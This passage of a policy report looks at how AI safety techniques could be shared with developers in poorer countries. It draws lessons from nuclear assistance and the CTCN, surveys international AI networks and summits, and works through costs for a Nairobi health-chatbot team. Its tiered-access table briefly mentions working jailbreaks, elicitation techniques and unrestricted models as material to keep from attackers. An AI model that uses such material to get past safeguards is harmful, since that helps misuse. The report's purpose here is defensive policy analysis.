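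The bargain's weakness is that scientists who learn to run a reactor also learn things that are useful for building a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000, to measure how much help each country had received by each year. After allowing for other influences, such as wealth and military disputes, it found that countries that had received more help were more likely to later seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This was true even of apparently harmless help, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann, who developed the argument in the book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), thinks all nuclear assistance carries some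 risk of spreading weapons.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the closest nuclear counterpart to an international body that provides technical assistance. The programme helps developing countries with everything from cancer treatment to uranium processing. The paper found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the part of the technology closest to making bomb material, were more likely to have a weapons programme later. This suggests that the kind of help matters, which is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate safe help from dangerous help.

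Neither study can easily show that the help caused the weapons programmes, because suppliers don't choose recipients at random. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that suppliers mostly used nuclear agreements to strengthen friendly countries, with very little evidence that norms or concern about proliferation decided who got help. A friendly country with dangerous neighbours is likely both to get help and to want a bomb. A country that already wants a bomb may also ask for civilian help as a first step. Statistical controls reduce these problems but can't remove them.

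The outcome is also rare. Only seven countries have built their first nuclear weapon since Eisenhower's speech, so a few unusual cases can change the result. Even if help greatly increases the relative risk, most recipients can still end up without a weapons programme. For example, if help doubled the yearly chance of starting one from a hypothetical 0.3% to 0.6%, the chance over 30 years would rise from about 9% to about 16%, and about five in six recipients would still not start one in that time.

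Four other scholars replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had already published research emphasising sensitive assistance, meaning direct help with bomb material or weapon design. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often have held back weapons programmes in developing countries. The case study is Yugoslavia, where contact with foreign laboratories gave scientists more independence from the state and more opportunities to leave. An AI programme could have the same effect if the engineers it trains in Nairobi take jobs in London, but that would reduce the benefit as well as the danger.

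The most direct challenge is the article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. According to the Belfer Center's summary of it, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The summary attributes this to timely intelligence and sanctions. Other governments watch nuclear energy programmes closely, and a country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment could lose a lot if they catch it seeking weapons. The finding doesn't directly contradict Fuhrmann, who counted agreements to provide help, because many countries that signed one never built a power station.

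On this account, proliferation stayed rare partly because people who worried about it created monitoring and penalties. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because nobody can count the copies of a test or a training method the way inspectors can weigh uranium, and no agency checks what recipients do with them. Nuclear assistance may have been fairly safe because of the inspections that went with it. If so, AI assistance without inspections would lack the safeguard that made nuclear assistance fairly safe.

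### Why the United States shared some locks

Some nuclear technology exists only to make weapons safer. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union, the country most likely to use nuclear weapons against it. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

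In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States made some such transfers and not others. He compares US dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, with Russia and China in the 1990s, and with Pakistan around the turn of the century. Both sides wanted to prevent accidents in all four cases, so that shared interest can't explain the differences. Ding attributes them to how complex the technology was and how much the people who would have to share it trusted each other. A simple lock can be shared with little more than a description. Later locks were part of the weapon's internal design, so explaining them properly required long contact between specialists, who would have to pass on tacit knowledge without revealing weapon secrets.

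American and Russian weapons scientists built up that kind of contact in the 1990s by repeatedly visiting each other's laboratories, and they worked together on warhead safety. American and Chinese laboratories had begun exchanges too, but these collapsed at the end of the decade amid accusations of Chinese espionage. The United States and Pakistan also distrusted each other. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had given Pakistan security equipment and training but withheld its locks, and that Pakistani officials feared American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

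Relations can also worsen after a successful start. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026.

Four cases from one country's history can't prove Ding's theory, especially since they differed in politics as well as technology. But the theory does fit what happens with AI techniques. A laboratory can publish a request filter as easily as the Americans described a simple lock. Teaching someone to test a model for dangerous abilities takes much longer and may reveal how the laboratory's own defences work. So the skills that most need deliberate transfer are also the hardest to transfer without revealing something else. Pakistan's fear could also arise with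 AI, since a ministry may suspect that a foreign filter contains hidden rules. Giving the ministry the code and training data would reassure it more than a promise that there are none.

### Open, vetted or withheld

Tiered access is meant to get most of the benefit of sharing without most of the danger. Nuclear suppliers have practised a version of it for decades, selling reactors fairly widely but restricting enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes how the United States has tried to deny this technology even to its closest partners. For AI, the following tiers seem reasonable given the evidence above.

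| Tier | What belongs in it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Open to anyone | Test software, general filters, published alignment recipes, tests of bias and errors in local languages, templates for safety frameworks and incident reports | Much of it is public already, and attackers gain little from it |
| Open to vetted users | Recent jailbreaks that still work, unpublished elicitation techniques, realistic hacking tests, large sets of harmful requests and answers | Testers need them, but attackers could use them too |
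| Withheld, with only the results shared | Detailed questions and marking keys on weapons, and models that developers have trained to answer any request | They could do serious harm for years, and the holder can run the tests for others |

The middle tier is the hardest to keep secure. If each vetted user has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, and the leaks are independent, 10 users have about a 10% chance of at least one leak that year and 100 users have about a 63% chance. Over five years, even 10 users have about a 40% chance. After one leak, everybody has the material. This tier therefore suits material that quickly loses its value, such as a jailbreak that developers will have fixed within months. Material that stays dangerous should go into the withheld tier.

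Techniques can also move between tiers. A jailbreak could become public once the affected developers have fixed it. A hacking test that seems safe to share this year may need more protection when weaker models can pass it, but by then it may be too late to recall the copies. The holder of a new test should therefore restrict access at first and widen it later.

Developers can share the protection that some safety techniques provide without sharing the hazardous details. A list of terms for filtering training data shows readers which subjects its creators thought dangerous, but a developer who downloads a model trained on the filtered data gets the benefit without seeing the list. Similarly, a developer can use a finished filter without seeing the harmful examples used to train it.

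### Dependence on gatekeepers

Critics of tiered access object that it leaves poorer countries dependent on whoever controls access. The nuclear precedent supports them. When President George W. Bush called in 2004 for a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that didn't already have it, the main group of nuclear suppliers couldn't agree. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Obama administration instead put conditions into some of its own bilateral agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries have this technology if they accept inspections, so a permanent ban would have divided its members according to whether they already had it. India's government had made a similar complaint about the whole system in the 1990s, calling it nuclear apartheid.

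Vetting can also exclude honest developers. Suppose 1,000 developers apply for access and 10 of them intend to misuse it. A check that rejects 80% of the bad applicants and 10% of the honest ones would let in two bad applicants and turn away 99 honest ones. Those 99 are unlikely to be a random sample, because laboratories tend to trust people with well-known employers, publications and mutual acquaintances, which a capable tester in Lilongwe may lack. The scepticism that Sienka Dounia described meeting when asking for access to models may have been of this kind. Applicants who are turned away also can't use the models to build the record that would help them gain access later.

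The withheld tier has a different drawback, which is that a developer who receives only results never learns to produce them and has to trust that the institute's test was sound. If the institute is American or British, a government elsewhere may reasonably wonder whether its companies get the same treatment as American or British ones.

Holders can partly answer these objections while keeping the tiers. They can publish their criteria, answer requests within a fixed time, explain refusals and allow appeals. A regional institute with good security could hold a copy of the most sensitive tests, though this would somewhat increase the risk of leaks. Testers can also learn most of the skills on harmless subjects. Someone who has written good questions on food chemistry, checked the marking and noticed when a model recognised the test has practised nearly everything that a test on weapons requires,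 except for the dangerous knowledge.

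## Who is spreading AI safety techniques now, and with what results?

Several international networks now share AI safety work. Those that deal most directly with safety techniques have few members or little money. The largest sum under discussion, $3 billion for a proposed UN fund, would go to AI capacity in general. Only the network of government AI safety institutes has published a substantial set of test results, and these measure how models behave, not whether outside help made any developer safer.

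| Body | Who belongs | What it offers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, mostly rich | Joint tests and testing methods | Running since 2024, with published tests |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research and civil society groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Local tests, guidelines for buyers | Launched February 2026, first projects planned for the following year |
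| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Southeast Asian governments | Coordination on AI risks | Set up under Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship |
| UN-backed network of AI capacity centres | 27 centres in five regions | Training, open computing and data | Launched July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to other countries under China's proposal | Cooperation on innovation, access and governance | Proposed July 2025 |
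| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | No members yet | Money for skills, data and computing | Proposed, with a $3 billion target |

None of these bodies appears to have had an independent evaluation like the CTCN's, and most are too new for one. Their budgets are also hard to compare, because the launch announcements contained much more detail about partners than about money.

### A small club of government testers

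Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new name describes its joint work fairly well, since most of it is about how to test models.

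Small developers can use some of this work for free, including the toolkit and the published results of the joint tests. But the network is a group of testers comparing methods, and a clinic can't request help from it as it could from a body like the CTCN.

Each member pays for its own institute. When the network began, governments and charities also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The American contribution included $3.8 million through USAID, the US aid agency, for AI work in partner countries. The US closed USAID in July 2025, so some of the money may never have arrived.

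According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in February 2026 that Kenya was the only member of the institutes' network from the Global South. India, Brazil and China were outside it, although India had its own institute by then. The joint tests probably included Swahili because Kenya was a member. The institutes also tested Telugu without India, but a country outside the network can't count on them to choose its languages.

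The network could admit many more countries to its language work, such as tests of privacy or medical advice in Yoruba, without giving them its most sensitive material. The reasonable case for keeping the group small applies to dangerous tests, because members that exchange details of them have to trust one another and each additional member makes a leak more likely.

### The Global South network

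Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. They were Digital Futures Lab, a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have a safety institute soon. Aneja argued that independent groups could do some of an institute's work, because they are close to where people use AI and can see risks that laboratory tests miss.

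Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said at the launch that in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that relies on literal translation could miss the start of labour.

The network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of how models perform in different languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project
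- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve the reporting of AI incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, with ITS Rio, including work on how AI affects labour markets
- tests of whether health information systems help doctors and other clinicians

Three of these projects are evaluation work, and the guidelines could give developers a reason to use it. Amir Banifatemi, the chief responsible AI officer at Cognizant, an IT services company, said at the launch that companies faced no penalty for being unsafe. A ministry that refuses to buy untested products would create such a penalty. The first year ends in February 2027, so it is early to expect evidence that any of the projects has changed a product.

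Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful, community-led testing could cover thousands of languages and keep up with new models. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said Africa had more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane worked on 50.

The total cost might be lower than these numbers suggest. At the prices in the Nairobi example, adapting 500 prompts would cost about $417 per language, or roughly $830,000 for 2,000 languages. Paying two native speakers to check 100 answers in each language would add $200,000 for every model tested. Finding suitable reviewers for all those languages would be much harder than covering these costs, and many models perform very poorly in most of them. A sensible programme would start with the languages people already use with chatbots.

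### Company promises and shared tools from New Delhi

At the summit that hosted the launch, leading AI companies also agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, promising to share data on how people use their systems and to develop tests of performance in more languages. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission, the government programme behind the summit, called the commitments a huge achievement and hoped the new network would help hold companies to them.

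Usage data could help a small team of testers decide what to test first, for example by showing that many people in Malawi ask a model about pregnancy. The second promise has less to do with safety, because a model can do well on school questions in Hindi and still help someone commit fraud in Hindi. Companies that write their own tests can also choose ones that make their products look good.

The summit's declaration also backed a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A library of prompts that native speakers had adapted and checked would be more useful than another place to download test software. Adapting prompts was the Nairobi team's largest expense, while test tools such as Inspect and Moonshot are already free.

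There is at least a count of what developers have done under an older scheme, the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Companies can report publicly under the code on how they manage AI risks. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, said that 25 organisations in nine countries had done so, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The reports show how open companies are about their risk management, but a company could describe it well and still do it badly.

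### Regional efforts in Southeast Asia and Africa

Malaysia led the creation of the ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, in 2025. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said governments cooperating in this way should aim to create institutions that survive a change of government, be able to enforce standards that might otherwise be strong only "on paper", and keep enough experts to anticipate the next risks. He named scams, other online fraud and deepfakes as the immediate concerns.

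All of this is about what governments need to do, and it is less clear what a small developer would receive. But the region has an advantage that most others lack, because Singapore already makes testing software and gives it away. In January it was also preparing test questions on harmful content in Southeast Asia, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, named better practical testing tools as a priority at the same New Delhi event. If the ASEAN network got those questions to developers in Jakarta and Manila and helped them interpret the results, it would be fully transferring a safety technique.

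Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced an African Compute Initiative, which will give researchers at universities across the continent access to modern graphics processors. AI Safety South Africa, a separate organisation, trains local people and researches evaluations.

Speakers at that event also wanted African safety institutes and better records of harm. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, said that a search for "Africa" in existing incident databases returned material on African Americans. Without local records, testers have to guess which failures are common. Thigo pleaded with African governments to work together instead of competing over data centres.

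### The UN's network of AI centres

The UN-backed network held its founding ceremony in Geneva on 5 July 2026, after almost two years of preparation. According to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), it covered institutions from 19 countries and organisations. Institutions representing Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union signed the framework at the ceremony. By late November the network had 27 centres, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

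The members plan to write a shared curriculum, open up access to computing and data, and organise academic exchanges. Fudan's description of the plans doesn't mention evaluation tools, safeguards or alignment methods, but the members could easily add them to the curriculum. A two-week module in which students write test questions, run them and argue about the marking would teach some of the tacit knowledge that students can't get from downloads alone.

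At least one founding member, Fudan's Global AI Innovation Governance Centre, has developed training on AI ethics and safety governance for officials and researchers from the Global South. The centre helped lead the preparations with institutions from Senegal and India. Its training probably helps officials write rules more than it helps engineers test models.

The number of centres is also a poor measure of results. The CTCN's Network is far larger, yet many of its members never formed a partnership with a national office. A better measure would be how many graduates of the UN network's courses went on to test a system that people use.

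The growing number of networks could become a burden, because an organisation with four testers can't send one to every meeting and still do much testing. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the launch of the Global South network that several others were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Narayanan and Danish (2026), in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, call for similar coordination across AI governance talks more broadly.

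### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

*古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026) reports that more than 250 delegates attended the Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. The summit issued a Call to Action instead of a negotiated agreement. The main request was for UN members to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, which Guterres urged them to develop within a year.

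allAfrica lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put all this into practice. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology, described it before the summit as neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use it to build their own safety systems.

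Only the last item on the list is technology transfer, but common approaches to testing could help small developers too. If regulators in Kenya and Ghana accepted the same test, a health service in Nairobi could pay for testing once and sell in both countries. The deadline looks ambitious, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push to meet it.

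Gill also pointed out that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures. A developer in a country without such a team may have nobody to call when an attacker takes over its AI agent.

Local testing came up repeatedly. Guterres wanted every country to be able to check whether AI systems work safely in its own conditions. But the most concrete proposal was for regional pools of graphics processors. These would help little with simple tests, where most of the cost is labour, and more with alignment training and testing agents.

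Other speakers wanted to put pressure on the companies that sell AI. Mottley said a buyer should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Eighteen national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Barbados has too few customers to impose such conditions alone. Caribbean governments have agreed to set up a joint commission to advise them on AI, and they would have more influence if they negotiated together.

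### The proposed $3 billion fund

Guterres called for the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building at the New Delhi summit in February. He said its $3 billion target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). That is true of the very largest companies, such as Amazon and Apple.

Nine months later the fund was still a proposal. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-check of the closing press conference in Bridgetown, confirms the target. It also corrects Guterres's statement that the General Assembly had proposed the fund, which was his office's idea. Neither the fact-check nor the news coverage of the summit gives a figure for money pledged. Someone may have made a pledge elsewhere, but the total pledged is probably zero or close to it.

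Whether the money comes as grants or loans will also matter. A 2025 United Nations report on paying for AI capacity distinguishes funding, such as grants that need no repayment, from financing in general, which includes loans and guarantees. A fund that mostly lent money would favour computing over safety testing, because a shared data centre can charge its users and repay a loan, while a safety test brings in no income.

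If the fund raised its full $3 billion target and spent 5% on safety techniques, they would receive $150 million, about three times the cash that the CTCN received in five years. That would pay for more than 54,000 tests like the one in Nairobi, far more than the available testers could carry out. If the fund raised only 1% of its target and spent 5% of that on safety, it could pay for about 550 tests.

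The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund already has a funding window for AI governance. The fund's annual report (2026) describes the window's work on the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This work gives more countries a voice. At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, Guterres counted 111 participating countries that had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

The leaders of the Dialogue's safety discussions want another trust fund to help poorer participants attend. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which Finlay wrote with Costa Rica's technology minister, also proposes trials in which regulators from several countries test AI products together. Joint trials would come closer to passing on practical skill than attending a meeting would.

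### How much of this is about safety techniques?

Only the institutes' network and the Global South network work mainly on safety techniques. The ASEAN network also works on safety, but mostly on policy. The UN's capacity centres, the proposed Global Fund and China's proposed organisation are mainly about access to AI, with safety as one subject among many.

Supporters of the broader approach can argue that the two are inseparable. Mottley told the summit that a country can't protect its people if it can't understand and supervise AI systems. Engineers who learn to adapt a model for Yoruba will have much of the skill they need to test it.

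But people with that skill don't necessarily test what they build. Z.ai and Mistral have many capable engineers, yet both did badly on risk assessment in the AI Safety Index. A programme that trains 1,000 people to build applications, and none to look for faults in them, could increase the number of unsafe products. General capacity funding would do more for safety if funders required each project that releases a system to publish a basic test of it.

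### American and Chinese offers

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, are also competing to supply poorer countries with AI. Each sponsored a UN resolution that members adopted by consensus in 2024. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one was about building capacity.

China mainly offers training and open-weight models that anyone can adapt. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, to promote joint innovation, wider access and coordinated governance. A year later, Guterres said in Shanghai that China's open-source strategy was "an enormous global success", according to UN India. He was speaking as a guest, and his remark was about how widely the models had spread, not how safe they were.

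The United States prefers to sell its AI technology abroad. A presidential order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, together with measures to keep them secure. In September 2025 the US government told the UN Security Council that it rejected international control of AI, although it stayed in the safety institutes' network and planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown.

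A small developer that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it if relations between governments worsen, but has to do most of the safety work itself. An American model hosted by a company usually comes with filters and updates, but the developer then depends on that company's prices and on US export rules. American companies also publish open-weight models, and Chinese companies also sell hosted ones, so developers can get either kind from either country.

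Both governments want customers and influence, and a supplier has little reason to train its customers to find faults in its own products. Recipients can get that training elsewhere. The Nairobi team, for instance, could run the same prompts through one Chinese and one American model and compare the answers before choosing one.

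## Would a body modelled on the climate regime work for AI safety?

A close copy of the CTCN would suit only some safety techniques. It could help small developers adapt filters and alignment methods to local languages if it worked in weeks instead of years. It would be a poor place to handle tests for dangerous abilities, and developers don't need it to get software they can already download. Most of the bodies that researchers and UN agencies have proposed are also meant mainly to spread AI in general rather than safety techniques.

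### What the proposals would share

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and named the CTCN as a promising model that the literature had hardly explored. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* cited it as a model for a global hub that would build AI capacity, ease technology transfer and coordinate technical assistance.

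UNCTAD wants the hub to help developing countries adopt, adapt and develop AI. The hub would mostly provide people and advice, because UNCTAD proposes a separate shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. UNCTAD addresses safety only indirectly, since it expects assistance that fits local needs to reduce misuse caused by a lack of expertise. It describes what the CTCN does but not how much technology has reached users through that work, which nobody has measured.

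*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes several possible bodies. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy, commission or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them to people whom the market serves badly. It is partly modelled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poorer countries. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers, with plenty of computing power and access to companies' models, to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Small developers might not learn safety techniques from either body, because the Collaborative could distribute AI systems without the techniques and the Safety Project could invent them without teaching anyone else to use them.

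In this scheme, an Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards and help others apply them, and it might also check compliance. Of these jobs, helping others apply the standards is closest to technology transfer for AI safety, but Ho and colleagues discuss it only briefly and mainly as support for national regulators.

Ho and colleagues write that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone", and that the Collaborative would also have to invest in education, infrastructure and local businesses. The UN's scientific panel has since agreed that access doesn't ensure benefit, according to UNIN. Ho and colleagues aren't sure that the Collaborative would do more good than other kinds of development aid. It might also spread dual-use systems, so it might have to exclude some states.

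The Safety Project could take researchers away from the laboratories that build the most advanced models, and companies might refuse to give it enough access to their models. Some of its work would need less access, because researchers can develop tests through a model's ordinary interface and can often use an older model to study internal workings.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from an Oxford group, makes safety a condition of sharing. It combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It is still mainly a plan for sharing AI, but it treats access and security as parts of one arrangement.

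The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) lists more concrete measures from a workshop. They include free baseline models that need little computing power, multilingual datasets and open interfaces, all with safety standards built in from the start. Small groups of countries with similar needs could also run alignment pilots together. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, similarly calls for knowledge-transfer programmes and partnerships with AI laboratories, but it aims to help countries develop their own AI products.

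### How closely AI safety resembles climate technology

A body for AI safety would have an advantage over its climate counterpart because an extra copy of a safety filter costs almost nothing, whereas a country that wants 1,000 solar pumps has to pay for each one. The CTCN can advise a ministry on pumps, but the ministry has to find the money for them elsewhere. An AI safety centre could advise a small developer on filters and install one the same afternoon.

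Delay matters much more for AI than for climate technology. A power station runs for decades, so a three-year wait for advice takes up little of its life. A developer who asked in early 2025 for help in copying Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and waited three years, would receive a design that had been out of date for two years, because its successor needs only 3.5% as much computing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. That is about 32-fold in three years, so a plan that rejected retraining as too expensive could be wrong by the time it arrived. Skills last longer than products, however, since someone who has learned to spot a badly marked answer can do it with the next model too.

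Requests to the CTCN go through government offices because its parent treaty is an agreement between states. That makes sense for a building code, which only a government can issue, but less sense for a four-person company that needs help setting a threshold. A government office could also block help for a newspaper or a sexual health service it disliked. Letting companies apply directly would avoid this, but the centre would then have to check for itself who the applicants were and what they planned to do.

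Know-how is harder to obtain than it was for solar power, where equipment makers competed to sell production lines. UNCTAD reports that company researchers contributed only 3.8% of academic papers on AI in 2023, although companies carry out most of the leading research. That figure overstates the secrecy, because companies also publish on their own websites, but those publications often leave out the practical details. Patents matter less than in the climate talks, because AI algorithms generally can't be patented except as software in a few jurisdictions, according to UNCTAD. If the leading laboratories stayed out of an AI centre's network, the network's members could teach only what they had read or worked out for themselves. Government institutes could fill part of this gap, because they have tested frontier models and don't sell competing products.

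No treaty obliges anyone to transfer AI safety techniques. This may matter less than it seems, since the ozone treaty succeeded with a vague transfer clause and firm deadlines. The more serious gap is that most small developers have no duty to use the techniques.

Developers also do not always gain from using safety techniques. The owner of a solar panel gets electricity, but a developer that tests its model for knowledge of pathogens has to pay for the test and may face a delay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety with other public goods that markets tend to undersupply, such as a stable climate. Some climate technology has the same problem. Capturing gas from a rubbish tip, for example, can cost the tip's owner money while the whole world benefits. This strengthens the case for a subsidy but weakens the case for a centre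 that waits for requests, because people rarely ask for help with something that doesn't benefit them.

Climate technology and AI safety techniques differ most sharply in their potential for misuse. A solar pump sent to the wrong applicant does little harm, but a detailed test on pathogens could help someone make a weapon. The CTCN has little need to vet its applicants for this kind of danger, but an AI centre would need secure computers, tiered access and the authority to refuse a government. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work requires advanced AI abilities, so a centre couldn't always share the safety work without sharing those abilities too.

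### Three requests from Nairobi

Suppose a new AI centre copied the CTCN's procedure. A national office would approve each request, the centre would rank it and draw up a plan, and network members would bid to carry it out. Suppose also that the Nairobi team with the six-language health service asked for a filter, a biological-risk test and an alignment recipe.

The team could download a filter without submitting an application, but it lacks a good threshold for its own users' messages. Two specialists spend four weeks in Nairobi, where native speakers label 3,000 messages and mark 150 of them as harmful. At a low threshold, the filter catches 135 of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 143 harmless ones. At a higher threshold, it catches 120 and wrongly blocks 29. The specialists can explain the choice, but the team has to decide whether catching 15 more harmful messages justifies blocking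 114 more harmless ones. Some of the harmless messages may be from users asking about an overdose because a child has just swallowed pills.

At $100 an hour, the specialists' 320 hours would cost $32,000. Having two people label each message, at three minutes per person and $10 an hour, would add $3,000. This request suits the CTCN's model well in everything but speed. If the centre took two years to choose the specialists, the team would probably have changed its filter, and perhaps its main model, before the specialists arrived. The labelled messages would still be useful for choosing a threshold for the next filter.

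The team would probably never request a biological-risk test, because it has little to gain from the answer. If a funder insisted on one, the national office could approve the request and the centre could write a plan, but the process would fail when the centre invited bids. The winning bidder would need the questions and marking key, which few members of a large network should have. An AI safety institute would have to run the test itself and tell the team only whether the result was above or below a level of concern.

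The team in Nairobi could make only limited use of a bad result. It could pick another model or add a stricter filter, but it couldn't recall the original weights. The company that released them could do more with the result, at least in its next release, and other developers that had adapted the same model would want to know too. An institute would therefore do better to test the original model once, without waiting for a request, and to retest only adapted versions that had changed in a relevant way.

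For the alignment recipe, the team wants to train its model on local judgements about good health advice. It pays people to compare 20,000 pairs of answers at two minutes a pair, which costs about $6,700. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 60 million tokens takes roughly 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over six hours on one A100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. At the $16.67 an hour used earlier, the computing costs about $107, and even twice that would be a small part of the total. A university in the network could teach the method in four weeks.

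After the specialists leave, the team has to repeat the training and safety tests whenever a better open-weight model appears. If its own staff can do this with the judgements they already have, computing and testing cost about $770, though judgements on an old model's answers gradually become less useful. Hiring the specialists for another four weeks adds $32,000. A contract that pays only for a finished model gives the specialists no reason to teach, so the centre should pay part of the fee only after the team has repeated the work without help.

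### Five ways to organise the help

| Design | Who has to act first | What drives the cost | Technique it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-driven help desk | A developer that knows it needs help | Number of requests | Local filters and alignment training |
| Fund tied to duties | Governments willing to accept duties | Number of developers covered | Tests and safeguards that bring their users little gain |
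| Shared testing service | Testers, or companies with closed models | Number of models | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Maintained open tools | A funder | Number of tools and languages | Test software, general filters and prompts |
| Safety at the source | Companies that release open-weight models | Number of original models | Filtering of training data |

Maintained tools and a shared testing service look like the best places to start, because the same work can serve many developers. Neither would help developers much if they lack the skill or motivation to use what it provides.

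#### A request-driven help desk

Developers know their users better than any international body does, and a help desk lets them choose what to work on. It can also pass on tacit knowledge. If many teams ask about the same failure in Swahili, the desk's staff learn what to build next and can publish the answer for everyone.

The main argument against a help desk is scale. If 2,000 developers asked for help in a year and each needed $35,000 of work, the desk would cost $70 million, about seven times the CTCN's yearly income. If ready-made answers could settle 1,800 requests at $500 each, the total would fall to $7.9 million. But the other 200 would still take 64,000 hours of work, or about 36 full-time specialists, and people with the right skills and languages are scarce. The desk also wouldn't help developers who never contact it.

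#### A fund tied to duties

A fund modelled on the ozone fund would pay the extra cost of safety to developers in countries that accepted common rules. The Nairobi team's test costs $2,747. If it lowered the chance of a dangerous answer by two percentage points, the team would save $1,000 on average, assuming, as before, that such an answer would cost it $50,000. The fund would pay the remaining $1,747 of the test's cost. The average loss avoided, including harm to patients, would be $11,000. The strongest argument for this design is that it gives developers both a reason to act and the means to do so.

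Supporters also see access to AI as a way to persuade governments to join. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists this among the reasons leading AI states may have for sharing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI and receive benefits to make up for the burden. Ho and colleagues suggest states could also restrict AI imports from countries without certification, much as they keep out flights from jurisdictions that don't meet aviation standards.

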